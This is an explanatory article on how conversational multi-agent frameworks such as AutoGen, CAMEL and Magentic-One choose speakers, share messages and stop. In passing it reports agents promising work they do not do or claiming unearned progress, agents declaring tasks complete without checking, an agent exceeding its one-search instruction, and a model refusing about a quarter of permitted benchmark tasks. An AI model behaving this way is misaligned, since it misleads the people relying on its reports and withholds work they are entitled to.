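# Conversation-centric multi-agent frameworks: how AutoGen and similar systems coordinate AI agents through natural language

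## What does it mean for AI agents to coordinate by conversation?

A conversation-centric multi-agent framework is a software library for building programs in which several AI agents work on one task by sending each other messages in ordinary language. The best-known example is AutoGen, which Microsoft Research released in August 2023. A developer describes a few agents (say, one that writes code and one that runs it) and gives them a task, which they work through by exchanging messages. The main alternative is graph-based orchestration, in which the developer specifies in advance which step may follow which. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that there were more than a hundred open-source agent frameworks by October 2025.

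### One small task

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is roughly a short word or part of one, and providers charge for a model's use by the token. An agent is a program that receives messages and answers or acts on them, usually by calling a language model.

Suppose a user wants the average price of the items in a spreadsheet. The first agent, the writer, sends the request to a language model, which returns a few lines of Python that open the file and average a column named "price". The model only produces text and cannot run the code, so the writer sends it to a second agent, the runner, which has no language model. The runner executes the code and sends back an error because the file has no column named "price". The writer gives the error to its model, the model returns new code that lists the column names first, and the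 runner's next message includes "unit_price". The model corrects the code once more to use that name, and the runner returns the average. The writer sends the result to the user and adds an agreed word that ends the conversation.

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes two standard agents, an assistant that writes code and a "user proxy" that runs the code or asks a human for input. By default, the assistant is instructed to reply "TERMINATE" when the work is complete.

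The runner could also have been a tool. In a tool call, the model outputs a request in a fixed format, typically the name of a function and its inputs. The surrounding program recognises the format, runs the function and adds the result to the text for the model's next call. As long as the runner only runs code, the two designs differ mostly in how the request and result are formatted. The choice starts to matter when the recipient can do something else with the message, such as ask a person for permission or consult a third agent before replying.

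A plain call to a model carries nothing over from the previous call. A developer guide from Microsoft illustrates this with two questions, "What's 2+2?" and "What about that number times 10?" To get the answer 40, the program has to send the first exchange along with the second question, because otherwise nothing in the model's input identifies "that number." Agents in a conversation therefore work from a transcript of the messages so far, which the program sends to the model again at every turn.

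When every turn resends all the earlier messages, the amount of text the models read grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If every message is *m* tokens long, the models read about *m* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* turns. Forty messages of 200 tokens make a transcript of only 8,000 tokens, but the models read about 156,000 tokens along the way. *CAMEL*, an early system of conversing agents, capped its conversations at 40 messages because of this growth. The context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can read in one call, also restricts the length of a conversation. Once a transcript outgrows it, the program has to cut or summarise some of the text, or stop.

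### Three decisions

Two agents are easy to coordinate. The writer and the runner alternate, each sees everything the other sends, and one word ends the exchange. With a third agent that checks code for safety, it is not obvious whether the runner or the checker should go next after the writer produces code. The checker may need to read the old error reports, or they may just fill up its context window. The job could count as finished when the code runs or when the checker approves it.

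Coordination here means deciding which agent acts next, which agents see each message, and when the work stops. A developer can make these decisions separately, for example by fixing the order of speakers while letting every agent read everything, or by letting a model choose the next speaker while keeping some messages private.

Stopping is probably the easiest of them to neglect, because a successful demonstration ends by itself. Wang and colleagues sorted the problems that developers raised in 8,710 GitHub discussions of agent projects, and attributed 25.6% of them to the rules for ending a task. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) calls one such failure the infinite agentic loop, a feedback path that keeps triggering costly actions, or keeps adding to the program's stored state, "without an effective stopping bound". This can happen when, for example, a program continues for as long as the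 model outputs another tool call, and nothing outside the model sets a limit. Repetition alone does not qualify, and the writer and runner above are supposed to repeat their steps.

A conversational framework makes these decisions mostly from the transcript. In AutoGen's group chat, as Wu and colleagues describe it, a manager component repeatedly picks the next speaker, collects that agent's reply and broadcasts it to the others. To pick the speaker, the manager can give a language model the conversation so far and ask which role should come next. The order of work may therefore differ between runs, and the developer may not know it in advance. All participants share the same context. The chat ends when a message contains the agreed keyword or when the program reaches a limit the developer set in code.

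In a graph-based framework, the developer defines the possible routes before the program runs. LangGraph, a widely used framework from the company LangChain, builds a program from state (a shared snapshot of the application), nodes (functions that read the state, do some work and return updates) and edges (fixed or conditional transitions to the next node). The spreadsheet task needs two nodes, "write" and "run". An edge always leads from "write" to "run". From "run", a conditional edge leads back to "write" if the state contains an error, and otherwise to the end. The "write" node can work from just the latest code and the latest error, without any chat history. The program stops when it reaches the end or hits a recursion limit, which caps the number of steps. LangGraph's graphs can contain loops, which LangChain lists among the standard control patterns, although Wang and colleagues mistakenly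 describe the graphs as acyclic (free of loops). A language model can still influence the route, but only by choosing among edges that the developer has defined.

The two designs overlap, since a developer can give a group chat a fixed speaking order, and a node in a graph can contain a whole conversation. It is therefore more useful to describe a system by how it handles each of the three decisions than by its label, and the early systems already handled them quite differently.

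### Where the idea came from

Software agents exchanged messages in formal languages long before language models existed. By 2023, chat models could follow plain English well enough to fill both roles in a conversation about a task, and several groups tried this within months of each other.

A chatbot needs a person to steer it, and a person who knows nothing about trading will steer a trading project badly. In CAMEL, Li and colleagues addressed this by giving the steering to a second model. A human supplies a rough idea, such as a trading bot for the stock market, and two roles. One agent turns the idea into a specific task, such as building a bot that trades on the mood of social media comments. Then an "AI user" playing a stock trader gives one instruction at a time, and an "AI assistant" playing a Python programmer answers each with a solution and the words "Next request." People write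 prompts only at the start, and after that the two agents prompt each other.

CAMEL's agents did not always keep to their roles. Some assistants started giving instructions. Others repeated the instruction back or promised work without doing it, and some pairs kept thanking each other or saying goodbye indefinitely. The prompts therefore contain lines such as "Never flip roles!", and the program ends a conversation under conditions such as a special end-of-task marker, three rounds without an instruction, or reaching the 40-message cap. On 100 tasks, human judges preferred CAMEL's solution in 76.3% of 453 votes, against 10.4% for a single answer from the same underlying model, GPT-3.5. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of conversation, since GPT-4, a stronger model, had first condensed each CAMEL transcript into a final solution.

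Multi-agent debate uses conversation differently, as a way for agents to revise their answers to the same question. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) was inspired by Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, which CAMEL also quotes. Several copies of one model answer a question independently, then read each other's answers and revise their own for a set number of rounds. The copies have no specialised roles, and no speaker has to be selected because every copy answers in every round. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8%, while a majority vote among agents reached only 69.0%. On grade-school maths, debate had a smaller advantage over a vote, 85.0% against 81.0%, which is about the size of the reported uncertainty. Du and colleagues also found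 cases in which every copy started with a wrong answer but the group reached the right one, which a vote on the initial answers could not do. Each extra copy or round requires more model calls.

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulates a software company in which agents talk freely within each subtask, but the order of work is fixed in advance. The work moves through design, coding and testing, and each phase is divided into subtasks. In each subtask, an instructor agent and an assistant agent talk until they agree, and the assistant can ask for missing details before it answers. Only the agreed solution moves on to the next phase, because the context windows of the time could not hold the full history. Qian and colleagues also argue that agents concentrate better with less to read.

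*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge et al., 2023) compares unconstrained dialogue to the game of telephone, in which a message degrades as players pass it along. The system's five roles (product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer) instead exchange documents and diagrams in set formats. Every agent publishes to a shared pool and subscribes only to the material relevant to its role, so the architect follows the product manager's requirements and can ignore the test reports. An agent starts work once all the documents it depends on have arrived. The engineer tests and repairs the code until the tests pass or three retries have been used. This process differs from a chat, and its dependencies make it resemble a graph.

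Each team reports that its own system outperformed the other's on software tasks that the team had assembled itself, so the scores are weak evidence on whether agents coordinate better through dialogue or documents.

AutoGen appeared in the same month as MetaGPT, from a team at Microsoft Research and three universities. It aimed to be more general, giving developers a set of parts for building many kinds of conversation, including a debate or a simulated company. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues compare it with three of the systems above and with BabyAGI, a script whose agents create, rank and carry out tasks.

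| | AutoGen | Multi-agent debate | CAMEL | BabyAGI | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose library | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Conversation pattern | static or dynamic | static | static | static | static |
| Runs code that a model wrote | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Human participants | yes, optional | no | no | no | no |

"Static" means that the pattern of who talks to whom stays the same whatever the input. By this account, only AutoGen let the pattern change during a run and let people join in. CAMEL was also a general library, and MetaGPT also ran code, so AutoGen's contribution on those two points was to combine them. The ability to run code may have mattered most in practice. CAMEL failed on most problems when Wu and colleagues tried it, mainly, they say, because it couldn't run code or use other tools. That fits the spreadsheet example, where the decisive message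 came from the Python interpreter, and a second language model might well have approved the faulty code.

The table is the AutoGen team's own account of its rivals in 2023. It leaves out ChatDev, and the team cautions that many of these projects were still changing. At least one cell is open to dispute, because the conference version of the CAMEL paper describes an optional critic, which can be a human, that chooses between the agents' proposals.

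AutoGen is now in maintenance mode, with no new features planned and the community maintaining it, according to the front page of Microsoft's *AutoGen* repository. Its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, reached version 1.0 in April 2026 with a graph-based workflow engine. It still offers group chat as one of several ways to organise agents (Microsoft, 2026).

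## How does AutoGen turn a program into a conversation?

In AutoGen's original design, the developer writes the agents and an opening message. The order of the work then depends on the agents' replies, whereas in an ordinary program the developer specifies the order in which functions run. Wu and colleagues call this approach conversation programming and divide it into computation and control flow. Computation is what an agent does to produce a reply, such as calling a model or running code. Control flow is the order in which agents do this and the conditions under which they do it. Both depend on the conversation. In the spreadsheet example, the writer produced new code only because the runner had replied with an error.

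### What happens when a message arrives

AutoGen's basic unit is the conversable agent, a software object that has a role and can send messages to other agents and reply to theirs. Its replies can come from a language model, a person, a tool or some mix of these. Every conversable agent has the same functions for sending, receiving and replying, so other agents can interact with it the same way whatever produces its replies.

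Suppose agent A calls its `send` function with agent B as the recipient. B's `receive` function takes the message and calls `generate_reply`, and B sends the resulting answer back to A. A's `receive` function then does the same with B's answer. Wu and colleagues call this auto-reply, and it continues until a message meets a termination condition. Each agent keeps a separate transcript for every agent it talks to.

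Most of the design is in `generate_reply`. It works through a list of reply functions, each of which returns a possible reply and a flag for whether that reply is final. AutoGen uses the first final reply and skips the remaining functions. The reference page for the class, Microsoft's *autogen.agentchat.conversable_agent*, gives the default order:

1. Check whether the conversation should end, and ask a person for input if the settings require it.
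2. If the message contains a function call, run the function and return the result.
3. If the message contains code and the agent has permission to run it, run it and return the output.
4. Call the language model.

An agent tries the model last, so one that can both run code and call a model will run any code it finds in a message and return the output without calling the model. If none of the functions gives a final reply, the agent sends a default reply, which is empty unless the developer sets one.

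Developers can add their own reply functions with `register_reply` and limit each one to messages from particular senders. By default, a new function goes ahead of the older ones. AG2, a fork (separately developed copy) of AutoGen that keeps the original design, gives a small example in *Generate Reply*. An agent named Calendar_agent has no model, only a registered function that returns the date and the day of the week. A second agent, Bob, has a model. Bob says hello, and Calendar_agent replies that it is Tuesday, 25 February 2025. Bob's model wrongly objects that this date is a Monday. Calendar_agent replies "Tuesday" again, and the exchange ends because the developer capped it at two turns. The function never reads the incoming message, so no objection, mistaken or valid, can change its answer.

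Once the developer has registered the reply functions and someone has sent the first message, auto-reply keeps the conversation going. Wu and colleagues argue that this requires no "extra control plane", their term for a special module that controls the flow. Each agent contains its own part of the workflow, and a developer can change one agent without rewriting the others.

This is clearly true of two agents, because the only possible next speaker is the other one. With three or more, replying to the sender no longer determines who should go next, and AutoGen's group chat has a manager that picks the speakers. The manager is itself a conversable agent and uses the built-in model reply to choose. That keeps the design uniform, but the manager is still a component whose job is to control the flow. Spreading control over the agents also makes it harder for a developer to predict what will happen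 next, because they have to work it out from several lists of reply functions. Microsoft later dropped `register_reply`, and its *Migration Guide for v0.2 to v0.4* presents the replacement as an end to "guessing" what a reply function does and which position it should have.

The ready-made assistant and user proxy (AssistantAgent and UserProxyAgent in code) are conversable agents with different settings. The table shows their defaults, from Microsoft's *autogen.agentchat.assistant_agent* and AG2's *UserProxyAgent*.

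| | AssistantAgent | UserProxyAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a language model | yes | no |
| Runs code | no | yes |
| Asks a person for input | never | at every message |

The user proxy first prompts the person for a reply. If the person skips the turn, the proxy runs any code in the assistant's message and replies with the output. The assistant receives both kinds of reply as messages from "the user".

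### Control in English and in Python

A developer can control such a conversation with instructions to the model, with Python code, or by passing control from one to the other.

The instructions mostly go into the system message, the standing text that the program puts in front of the conversation at every model call. Wu and colleagues present AssistantAgent's long default system message as an example of programming in natural language, combining role play, control flow, limits on the form of the output, instructions that help with automation, and grounding. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._coding_assistant_agent* contains a later version, which tells the model to check the result of running the code and, if there is an error, to fix it and output the code again. In Python this would be a loop with a condition inside it. The message also tells the model to revisit its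 assumptions and try another approach if the code runs but the task remains unsolved, which seems hard to write in Python.

Other lines adapt the model's text to the program that will read it. For example, they tell the model to use the `print` function for its results, which it otherwise may not see. When Wu and colleagues tested AutoGPT, a single-agent program, on two maths problems, it failed all six attempts because its code never printed the answer.

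Wu and colleagues write that models "do not follow all the instructions perfectly", so the rest of the system has to handle the exceptions. They found that GPT-4 followed the instructions better than GPT-3.5. They add that some instructions are ambiguous, and that a developer can either make these more precise or leave them flexible and handle the different outcomes in the other agents.

The wording of the instruction to write "TERMINATE" when the work is complete can affect whether code runs. A model might put the keyword in the same message as its code, since writing the code could reasonably count as completing the task. The user proxy checks for the keyword before it looks for code, so if no person is there to step in, the conversation ends and the code never runs. The later version asks for the keyword only "when code has been executed and task is complete", probably to prevent this.

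Python code can set the termination condition, the maximum number of automatic replies, the rules for running tools, and how often to ask a person for input. These settings apply whatever the model writes.

Control passes from English to Python when the model requests a function call and the program runs the function. It passes the other way when a custom reply function calls a model to make a decision. Wu and colleagues' chess program uses a reply function of this kind. A player, human or AI, sends a "board agent" a message that may contain jokes as well as a move. The board agent's reply function has a model extract the move and write it in a standard notation. Ordinary code, which contains the rules of chess, then tries to play the move on the board. If the move is illegal, the board agent replies with an error and the player has to try again.

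Keywords are a simpler way to connect the two. In a question-answering system that Wu and colleagues built, one agent retrieves passages from a collection of documents and the other uses a language model to try to answer from them. The model is instructed to reply "UPDATE CONTEXT" if it judges that the passages don't contain the answer, and the first agent's code then fetches the next most similar passages. In their test, about 19.4% of the questions led to at least one such request.

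### One problem, message by message

Wu and colleagues show a complete run in which the two ready-made agents solve a maths problem without human input. The problem is to simplify (√160/√252) × (√245/√108) and rationalise the denominator, which means removing any square roots from it. The run has four messages, two of which GPT-4 wrote.

The user proxy sends the problem to the assistant as the first message. The assistant has no code to run and nobody to ask, so its reply functions lead to a model call.

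The second message is the model's reply, a short Python program with an explanation. The program uses sympy, a library for exact symbolic mathematics that Wu and colleagues had installed beforehand. When they gave the same problem to a LangChain agent that also used GPT-4, the model used Python's ordinary maths library and returned the decimal 1.2001… instead of a simplified expression. The explanation in the AutoGen run wrongly describes the program as building the fraction with `Rational`, a function that the program imports but never uses. This mistake had no effect because the user proxy runs only the code.

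The user proxy produced the third message using code alone, with no model deciding whether to run the code block or return the result to the assistant. Its reply functions found the code block but no termination keyword or function call, so the user proxy ran the block and replied that it had succeeded, with the output `5*sqrt(42)/27`.

The fourth message is the single word "TERMINATE". The model sent it after reading the output and judging that it answered the question, and the program detected the keyword and ended the conversation. The answer was correct, but a model can misjudge even when the right answer is available. ChatGPT with a plugin for the Wolfram Alpha calculator received one correct and one incorrect answer to this problem, and reported the incorrect one.

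The assistant never restated the answer or showed that it had checked it, although the later version of the system message asks the model to verify its answer carefully. A program that showed the user only the last message would show "TERMINATE". In version 0.2 the developer can avoid this by having a model summarise the conversation at the end, but this requires another model call.

### Conversations inside conversations

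Before it responds, an agent can hold a separate conversation with someone else and use the outcome in its reply. Wu and colleagues illustrate this nesting with a student working on a maths problem with an AI assistant. A human expert, who has their own assistant, is available to help.

The student's assistant can call a function named `ask_for_expert` if it can't solve the problem or the student isn't satisfied with the solution. Its model writes an opening message, which may be the problem itself or a request to check a solution. The conversation with the student pauses while the expert and the expert's assistant discuss the message. The function returns the last message of their discussion, which the student's assistant uses to continue with the student. The student sees only a single, delayed reply. Apart from the agents' settings, the developer only has to write a few lines for the function.

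Only the opening question and the final answer pass between the two conversations. This keeps the student's transcript short, but the expert receives only what the assistant's model included in the question. If the question leaves out what the student has already tried, the expert may well suggest it.

In this example, a model decides whether to start the second conversation. A developer can instead write a custom reply function that starts one under fixed conditions. The chess program has private conversations of this kind, in which each player settles on a legal move with the board agent before the opponent receives anything.

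A similar structure determines whether a safety checker or the runner goes next after the writer, a question that came up with the spreadsheet. Wu and colleagues used three agents to rebuild OptiGuide, which answers questions about supply chains by writing and running code. The Commander receives the user's question and passes it to the Writer, which returns code. The Commander sends the code to the Safeguard and runs it only if the Safeguard clears it. Then the Writer interprets the results for the user. If the Safeguard objects or the code fails, the Commander returns the problem to the Writer. The Writer and the Safeguard each talk only to the Commander, so the order stays fixed and neither sees the other's full conversation.

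### The 2025 redesign

Microsoft rewrote AutoGen from scratch for version 0.4, released in January 2025. According to Microsoft's announcement, *AutoGen v0.4*, users had struggled with the architecture, an inefficient programming interface, and limited ways to debug a run or intervene in it. Auto-reply probably contributed to the difficulty with debugging and intervention, because each agent passes its reply directly to the next one, so there is no obvious place outside the agents to watch a message or hold it back.

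In the new version, the lowest layer, Core, delivers messages through a separate program called the runtime. In *AutoGen v0.4*, a talk on the release, Bansal describes Core as an actor model, a way to program systems in which many things happen at once. Each actor does its own work and exchanges messages with the others. Messages are asynchronous, so an agent can send one and carry on without waiting for a reply. Because the agents no longer handle delivery, they can run in separate processes or even be written in different programming languages.

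Core uses typed messages, whose fields and data types the developer declares in advance. An agent can have one function for text messages and another for images, and the matching function runs when the runtime delivers a message. A text message can still contain ordinary English.

Microsoft's *Message and Communication* describes two ways to send a message. A direct message goes to a named agent, and the sender can wait for the response, much as a program waits for a function to return. A broadcast goes to a topic, and the runtime delivers it to every agent subscribed to that topic. The runtime discards any response that a recipient's function returns to a broadcast, so the recipient has to send a new message to reply. Agents don't receive their own broadcasts, which Microsoft says is to prevent infinite loops, though two agents that each broadcast a new message whenever they receive one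 from the other could presumably still loop forever.

Subscriptions let a developer choose which messages each agent receives without changing the agents. In an example from Microsoft's *Topic and Subscription*, a program has a triage agent, a coder and a reviewer. If all three subscribe to one topic, they all receive everything. If the triage agent subscribes to "triage" and the other two to "coding", the triage agent doesn't receive the discussion of the code. A topic can also have a source, such as the address of a bug report. The runtime then creates a separate triage agent for each report, so messages about different reports don't mix. If a topic has no subscribers, the runtime doesn't deliver its messages.

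In Core, an agent normally starts work when it receives a message, so deciding who sees a message largely decides who acts next. AgentChat, the layer above Core, separates these two decisions again. It replaces the original AutoGen interface and organises agents into teams. In the simplest kind of team, the agents take turns in a fixed order. Each publishes its message to all the others, but only the agent whose turn it is replies. The team also has its own termination condition, such as someone writing "TERMINATE" or the team exchanging ten messages. In the older version, this condition was set on individual agents.

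The agent that writes code and the agent that runs it now need such a team. Microsoft's migration guide shows the same small coding task in both versions. In the old one, the user proxy starts a chat with the assistant. In the new one, the assistant and a "code executor" agent are members of a team that alternates between them and controls when the conversation stops. The two-agent conversation, which ran without a control module in 2023, now has one.

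The user proxy now only collects input from a person. The code executor runs code, and the assistant runs its own tools instead of messaging another agent to run them. In version 0.2, using a tool required two agents, one to request the call and one to carry it out. Microsoft reports numerous problems with this arrangement in group chats, where requests didn't always reach the agent that was supposed to run them.

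Microsoft also removed a function for running several chats in sequence. According to the migration guide, users often struggled to make it work, when a few lines of plain Python would have connected the steps. Describing a fixed sequence as a conversation had apparently made the program harder to write.

In the new version, nesting doesn't always keep conversations apart. When one team is a member of another, every message reaches the members of both, according to Microsoft's guide to AutoGen's successor. For a private conversation like the expert's, the developer has to wrap the inner team in a custom agent and choose what goes in and out. In one of Microsoft's examples, the inner team is two agents that take turns adding one to a number. The outer agent passes in 1, the inner team runs for five turns, and the outer agent replies with 6.

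Microsoft later judged Core too complex for most users and teams too limiting for complex behaviour, and said that moving between the two added further complexity.

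## Who speaks next in a group of agents, and when does it stop?

The manager of an AutoGen group chat repeatedly selects a speaker, collects the reply and broadcasts it. In the 2025 version, the program then checks the termination condition and either ends the chat or selects the next speaker.

AutoGen's main kinds of group chat differ in how they select the next speaker. They all broadcast every reply, so changing the selection rule affects who acts next but not who reads what.

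### Fixed rotation and choice by a model

The simplest rule is a fixed rotation, in which the agents speak in the order of a list and then start again at the top. Microsoft's example for Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor, is a short function that divides the round number by the number of agents and uses the remainder as a position in the list. Rotation needs no model call to choose the speaker, and the developer knows the order in advance. It suits a writer and a critic, who would alternate anyway. In a larger group it can waste turns. For example, a safety checker gets a turn in every cycle, even when there is no new code to check.

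The manager can instead use a language model to choose the next speaker. According to Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*, the program gives the model each agent's name and a short description, the conversation so far, and the list of candidates, and the model returns a name. The model doesn't receive the agents' full instructions, so it may pass over an agent whose description is vague. By default, the same agent can't speak twice in a row.

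In Microsoft's example, a planner, a web searcher and a data analyst have to find the Miami Heat's top scorer in the 2006–07 season and the percentage change in his rebounds between the next two seasons. The planner speaks first and lists four subtasks, each with an agent's name beside it. The list is only text in the transcript, and the model that selects the next speaker has to infer the team's progress from it. It picks the searcher three times, then the analyst, who calculates a rise of 85.98%, and finally the planner, who summarises the findings and writes "TERMINATE". The developer had to allow agents to take consecutive turns because the searcher's instructions permit only one search at a time.

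A developer can override the model with a function that takes the messages and returns an agent's name, or returns nothing to leave the choice to the model. Microsoft runs the same task again with a function that gives the planner a turn after every specialist to check progress. In this run the searcher makes two searches in a single turn, against its instructions, which the function doesn't prevent because it only controls who speaks.

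Microsoft advises against putting too many instructions in the selection prompt, especially for small models. A developer who is writing several conditions for each agent should probably use a function or split up the task. Developers can also have the model choose from a shorter list of agents. The classic version of AG2, the AutoGen fork, accepts a graph of valid transitions to limit the choice, according to AG2's *Customized GroupChat flows*. It also has random and manual selection. By default, AG2 allows two retries for selecting a speaker, presumably because a model's answer may name no agent or more than one.

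### A pilot study with twelve tasks

The wording of the selection prompt may matter too. Wu and colleagues compared two versions in a pilot study with 12 tasks they wrote themselves. One task was to calculate the profit from buying 200 Apple shares at the lowest price of the last 30 days and selling them at the highest, and save the result in a file. The group had a user proxy, an engineer, a critic and a code executor. One prompt presented the choice of speaker as a role-play. The other, which they call task-based, combined the roles, the chat history and the next speaker's task. They also tried a plain two-agent chat.

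| | Two agents | Group chat, role-play prompt | Group chat, task-based prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 12, GPT-4 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| Successes out of 12, GPT-3.5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Average model calls, GPT-4 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Average model calls, GPT-3.5 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Termination failures, GPT-4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Termination failures, GPT-3.5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues write that the role-play prompt led to more successes, fewer model calls and fewer termination failures than the task-based one. Their figures support only the claim about successes. The role-play prompt used more calls (4.5 against 4 with GPT-4), and neither version of the group chat had any termination failures. The other two claims are true only if the role-play prompt is compared with the two-agent chat. Fewer calls aren't necessarily better, since a group that stops before finishing the task also makes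 few calls.

Twelve hand-made tasks are weak evidence that one prompt is better than the other. If the two prompts were equally good, Fisher's exact test gives about a three in ten chance of a gap as large as 11 against 8. Repeating the study might also change the results, because the same agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next on identical input (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *InconLens*).

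Two agents with GPT-3.5 had 8 successes and 9 termination failures in 12 tasks, so in at least five tasks they solved the problem and then failed to stop properly.

### Handoff

In a handoff, the current speaker chooses the next one. OpenAI introduced the pattern, and AutoGen's version is a team called Swarm. Each agent has a tool for every other agent it may transfer to, and calling one adds a handoff message to the transcript. In Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._swarm_group_chat*, the program searches the transcript backwards for the most recent handoff message and gives the turn to the agent named there, so a speaker that hasn't handed over speaks again.

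Microsoft illustrates this with a customer who wants a refund for a flight. A travel agent receives the request and hands off to a refund agent, which asks for the flight number. That question doesn't contain a handoff, so the refund agent also gets the next turn and uses it to hand off to the user. The run then pauses until the customer types the number. The refund agent issues the refund and hands back to the travel agent, which confirms it and ends the conversation. If the refund agent had not handed off after its question, it would have had to continue without the answer. The instructions for both agents therefore tell them to send their message first and then hand off to the user.

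With handoffs, no separate model has to read the transcript to pick a speaker, but three of the six model calls in this example only transferred control. Those three calls account for 641 of the 1,370 tokens that the models read. Some models can also make several tool calls at once, so an agent might make conflicting handoffs to two other agents. Microsoft recommends turning this ability off.

The agent that hands over has just done the work, so it may be best placed to choose what happens next. But its only information about the other agents is what the developer has provided. That is enough in the refund example, because the two agents have clearly different jobs. In Microsoft's larger example, a team for stock research, every specialist has instructions to hand back to a planner when it finishes. This makes the planner a central coordinator, although the pattern doesn't require one.

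Microsoft's *A Tour of the Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) explains that in Agent Framework, the developer declares the agents and the directed edges between them, and the framework adds the transfer tools. The agents decide who speaks next, but only within that small graph. The framework also detects circular routing, in which agents could keep passing a task around indefinitely. According to Microsoft's *Design agent handoff message schemas*, the framework broadcasts the conversation history to all participants after each turn, so the agent that receives the next turn already has the full context.

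### Magentic-One and its ledgers

None of these rules requires anyone to track the group's progress. In *Magentic-One*, Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave this job to an orchestrator, an agent that plans the work, chooses each speaker and tells it what to do. They built the system on AutoGen 0.4 for open-ended tasks involving websites and files. Of the four agents the orchestrator directs, WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads local files, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal runs them without using a language model.

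The orchestrator starts with a task ledger that lists the facts it already has, the facts to look up, the facts to work out, and educated guesses. The guesses let it use information from the model's training while marking that information as uncertain. Then it reads the descriptions of the team and adds a step-by-step plan in ordinary language. The plan is a hint that neither the orchestrator nor the other agents have to follow exactly.

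Before each step, the orchestrator fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions:

1. Is the request fully satisfied?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should speak next?
5. What should that agent be told or asked?

If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, a stall counter goes up by one. While the count is two or lower, the orchestrator keeps picking the next agent, which gives the team a chance to recover from small errors. Once the count exceeds two, the orchestrator reviews what went wrong and what it has learned, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and start again from that plan. The cycle repeats until the orchestrator judges that the task is complete or the program reaches a limit on attempts or time. The orchestrator then reviews the transcript and the ledger and gives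 an answer, or its best guess.

Fourney and colleagues show a run in which the user supplies an image of a Python script. The script outputs the address of a web page containing a C++ program, and the user wants a sum calculated from that program's output. FileSurfer extracts the script from the image, Coder analyses it and ComputerTerminal runs it. WebSurfer then opens the page and extracts the C++ code, which Coder analyses and ComputerTerminal runs. A fixed rotation would suit this task poorly, because it needs Coder and ComputerTerminal twice but FileSurfer and WebSurfer only once.

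The stall counter is ordinary code, but it depends on a model's judgement of whether the team is making progress. When Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o label the problems in their logs, the most common label was for agents that repeated unproductive actions, such as the same failed web search, and the second most common was for tasks marked as complete without enough checking. So judging whether the team was stuck and whether it had finished still caused frequent problems, even though the ledger was supposed to make both judgements explicit.

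*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research that leaves less of this to the models. Its task ledger is a structured record, kept outside the conversation, of every task's ID, description, owner and status. Software checks that the fields are complete and that every pending task has an owner. This is meant to stop agents from using vague language to claim progress they haven't made. An agent could presumably still mark an unfinished task as "done", but the false entry would be easy to find.

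Fourney and colleagues tested Magentic-One between August and October 2024 on three benchmarks. GAIA has questions that require several steps and tools, AssistantBench has time-consuming questions about real websites, and WebArena has tasks on imitation websites. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, except for AssistantBench, where it gives an accuracy score that allows partial credit.

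| | GAIA | AssistantBench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 6.7 | 16.5 | 14.9 |
| Magentic-One with GPT-4o | 32.3 | 25.3 | 32.8 |
| Magentic-One with GPT-4o and o1-preview | 38.0 | 27.7 | not reported |
| Best other system, October 2024 | 40.5 | 26.4 | 57.1 |
| Humans | 92.0 | not reported | 78.2 |

The comparison with GPT-4 alone overstates the design's benefit, because GPT-4 is older than GPT-4o and had no team of tools around it. The WebArena result is missing because o1-preview refused 26% of the tasks on one of the sites. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in the table, so these scores can't show how the same design would perform with them.

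A second experiment is more informative about the ledgers. Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with AutoGen's plain group chat, which only picks the next speaker, and performance on GAIA's validation questions fell by 31%. The drop must be relative, since the full system solved only about a third of GAIA's test questions. Removing a single worker agent lowered performance by 21% to 39%, so the orchestrator's extra work mattered about as much as having a browser or a file reader. But the replacement removed the ledgers, planning, loop detection and explicit instructions all at once, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them helped.

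With the extra work, most problems took dozens of steps and model calls, which could cost several dollars and take tens of minutes per task. Fourney and colleagues suggest that this overhead is worthwhile on long tasks but introduces errors on short ones. Their AssistantBench results fit this explanation, but their GAIA results don't. With o1-preview, Magentic-One scored slightly higher than the best other system on GAIA's easiest questions (54.8% against 53.8%) and lower on the hardest (22.9% against 26.5%).

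Others have continued to use the design. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) builds on it, and *AgentX* (2025) describes runs in which each agent passes on its reflections on a tool's output instead of its whole context. The software now has a successor, Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced in July that "magentic", group chat and handoff orchestration were stable in both Python and .NET. Developers can set separate limits on rounds, stalls and resets.

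### Four ways to stop

A group of agents needs a rule for stopping as well as a way to choose the next speaker. A Swarm team without a termination condition or turn limit runs indefinitely, but AG2's classic group chat has a default limit of ten rounds.

Microsoft's *Termination* lists eleven built-in conditions for stopping an AutoGen team. The most important are a keyword, a message limit, a token limit and an external signal. Each condition is code that receives the latest messages and returns either a stop message or nothing. The team runs this check once after each agent's full response, even if the response involved several tool calls.

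A keyword can end the conversation too early, because the program only looks for the text. A planner that writes "I will say TERMINATE when the analyst is done" ends the run immediately. If the model leaves out the keyword, the conversation may end too late or never. Even when the keyword appears on time, it reflects only the model's judgment. In one of Microsoft's examples, one agent writes a haiku about the weather in Paris and a critic reviews it. The critic objects that the first line, "Gentle rain whispers", has four syllables, although it has five, and writes "APPROVE" once the poet has changed it.

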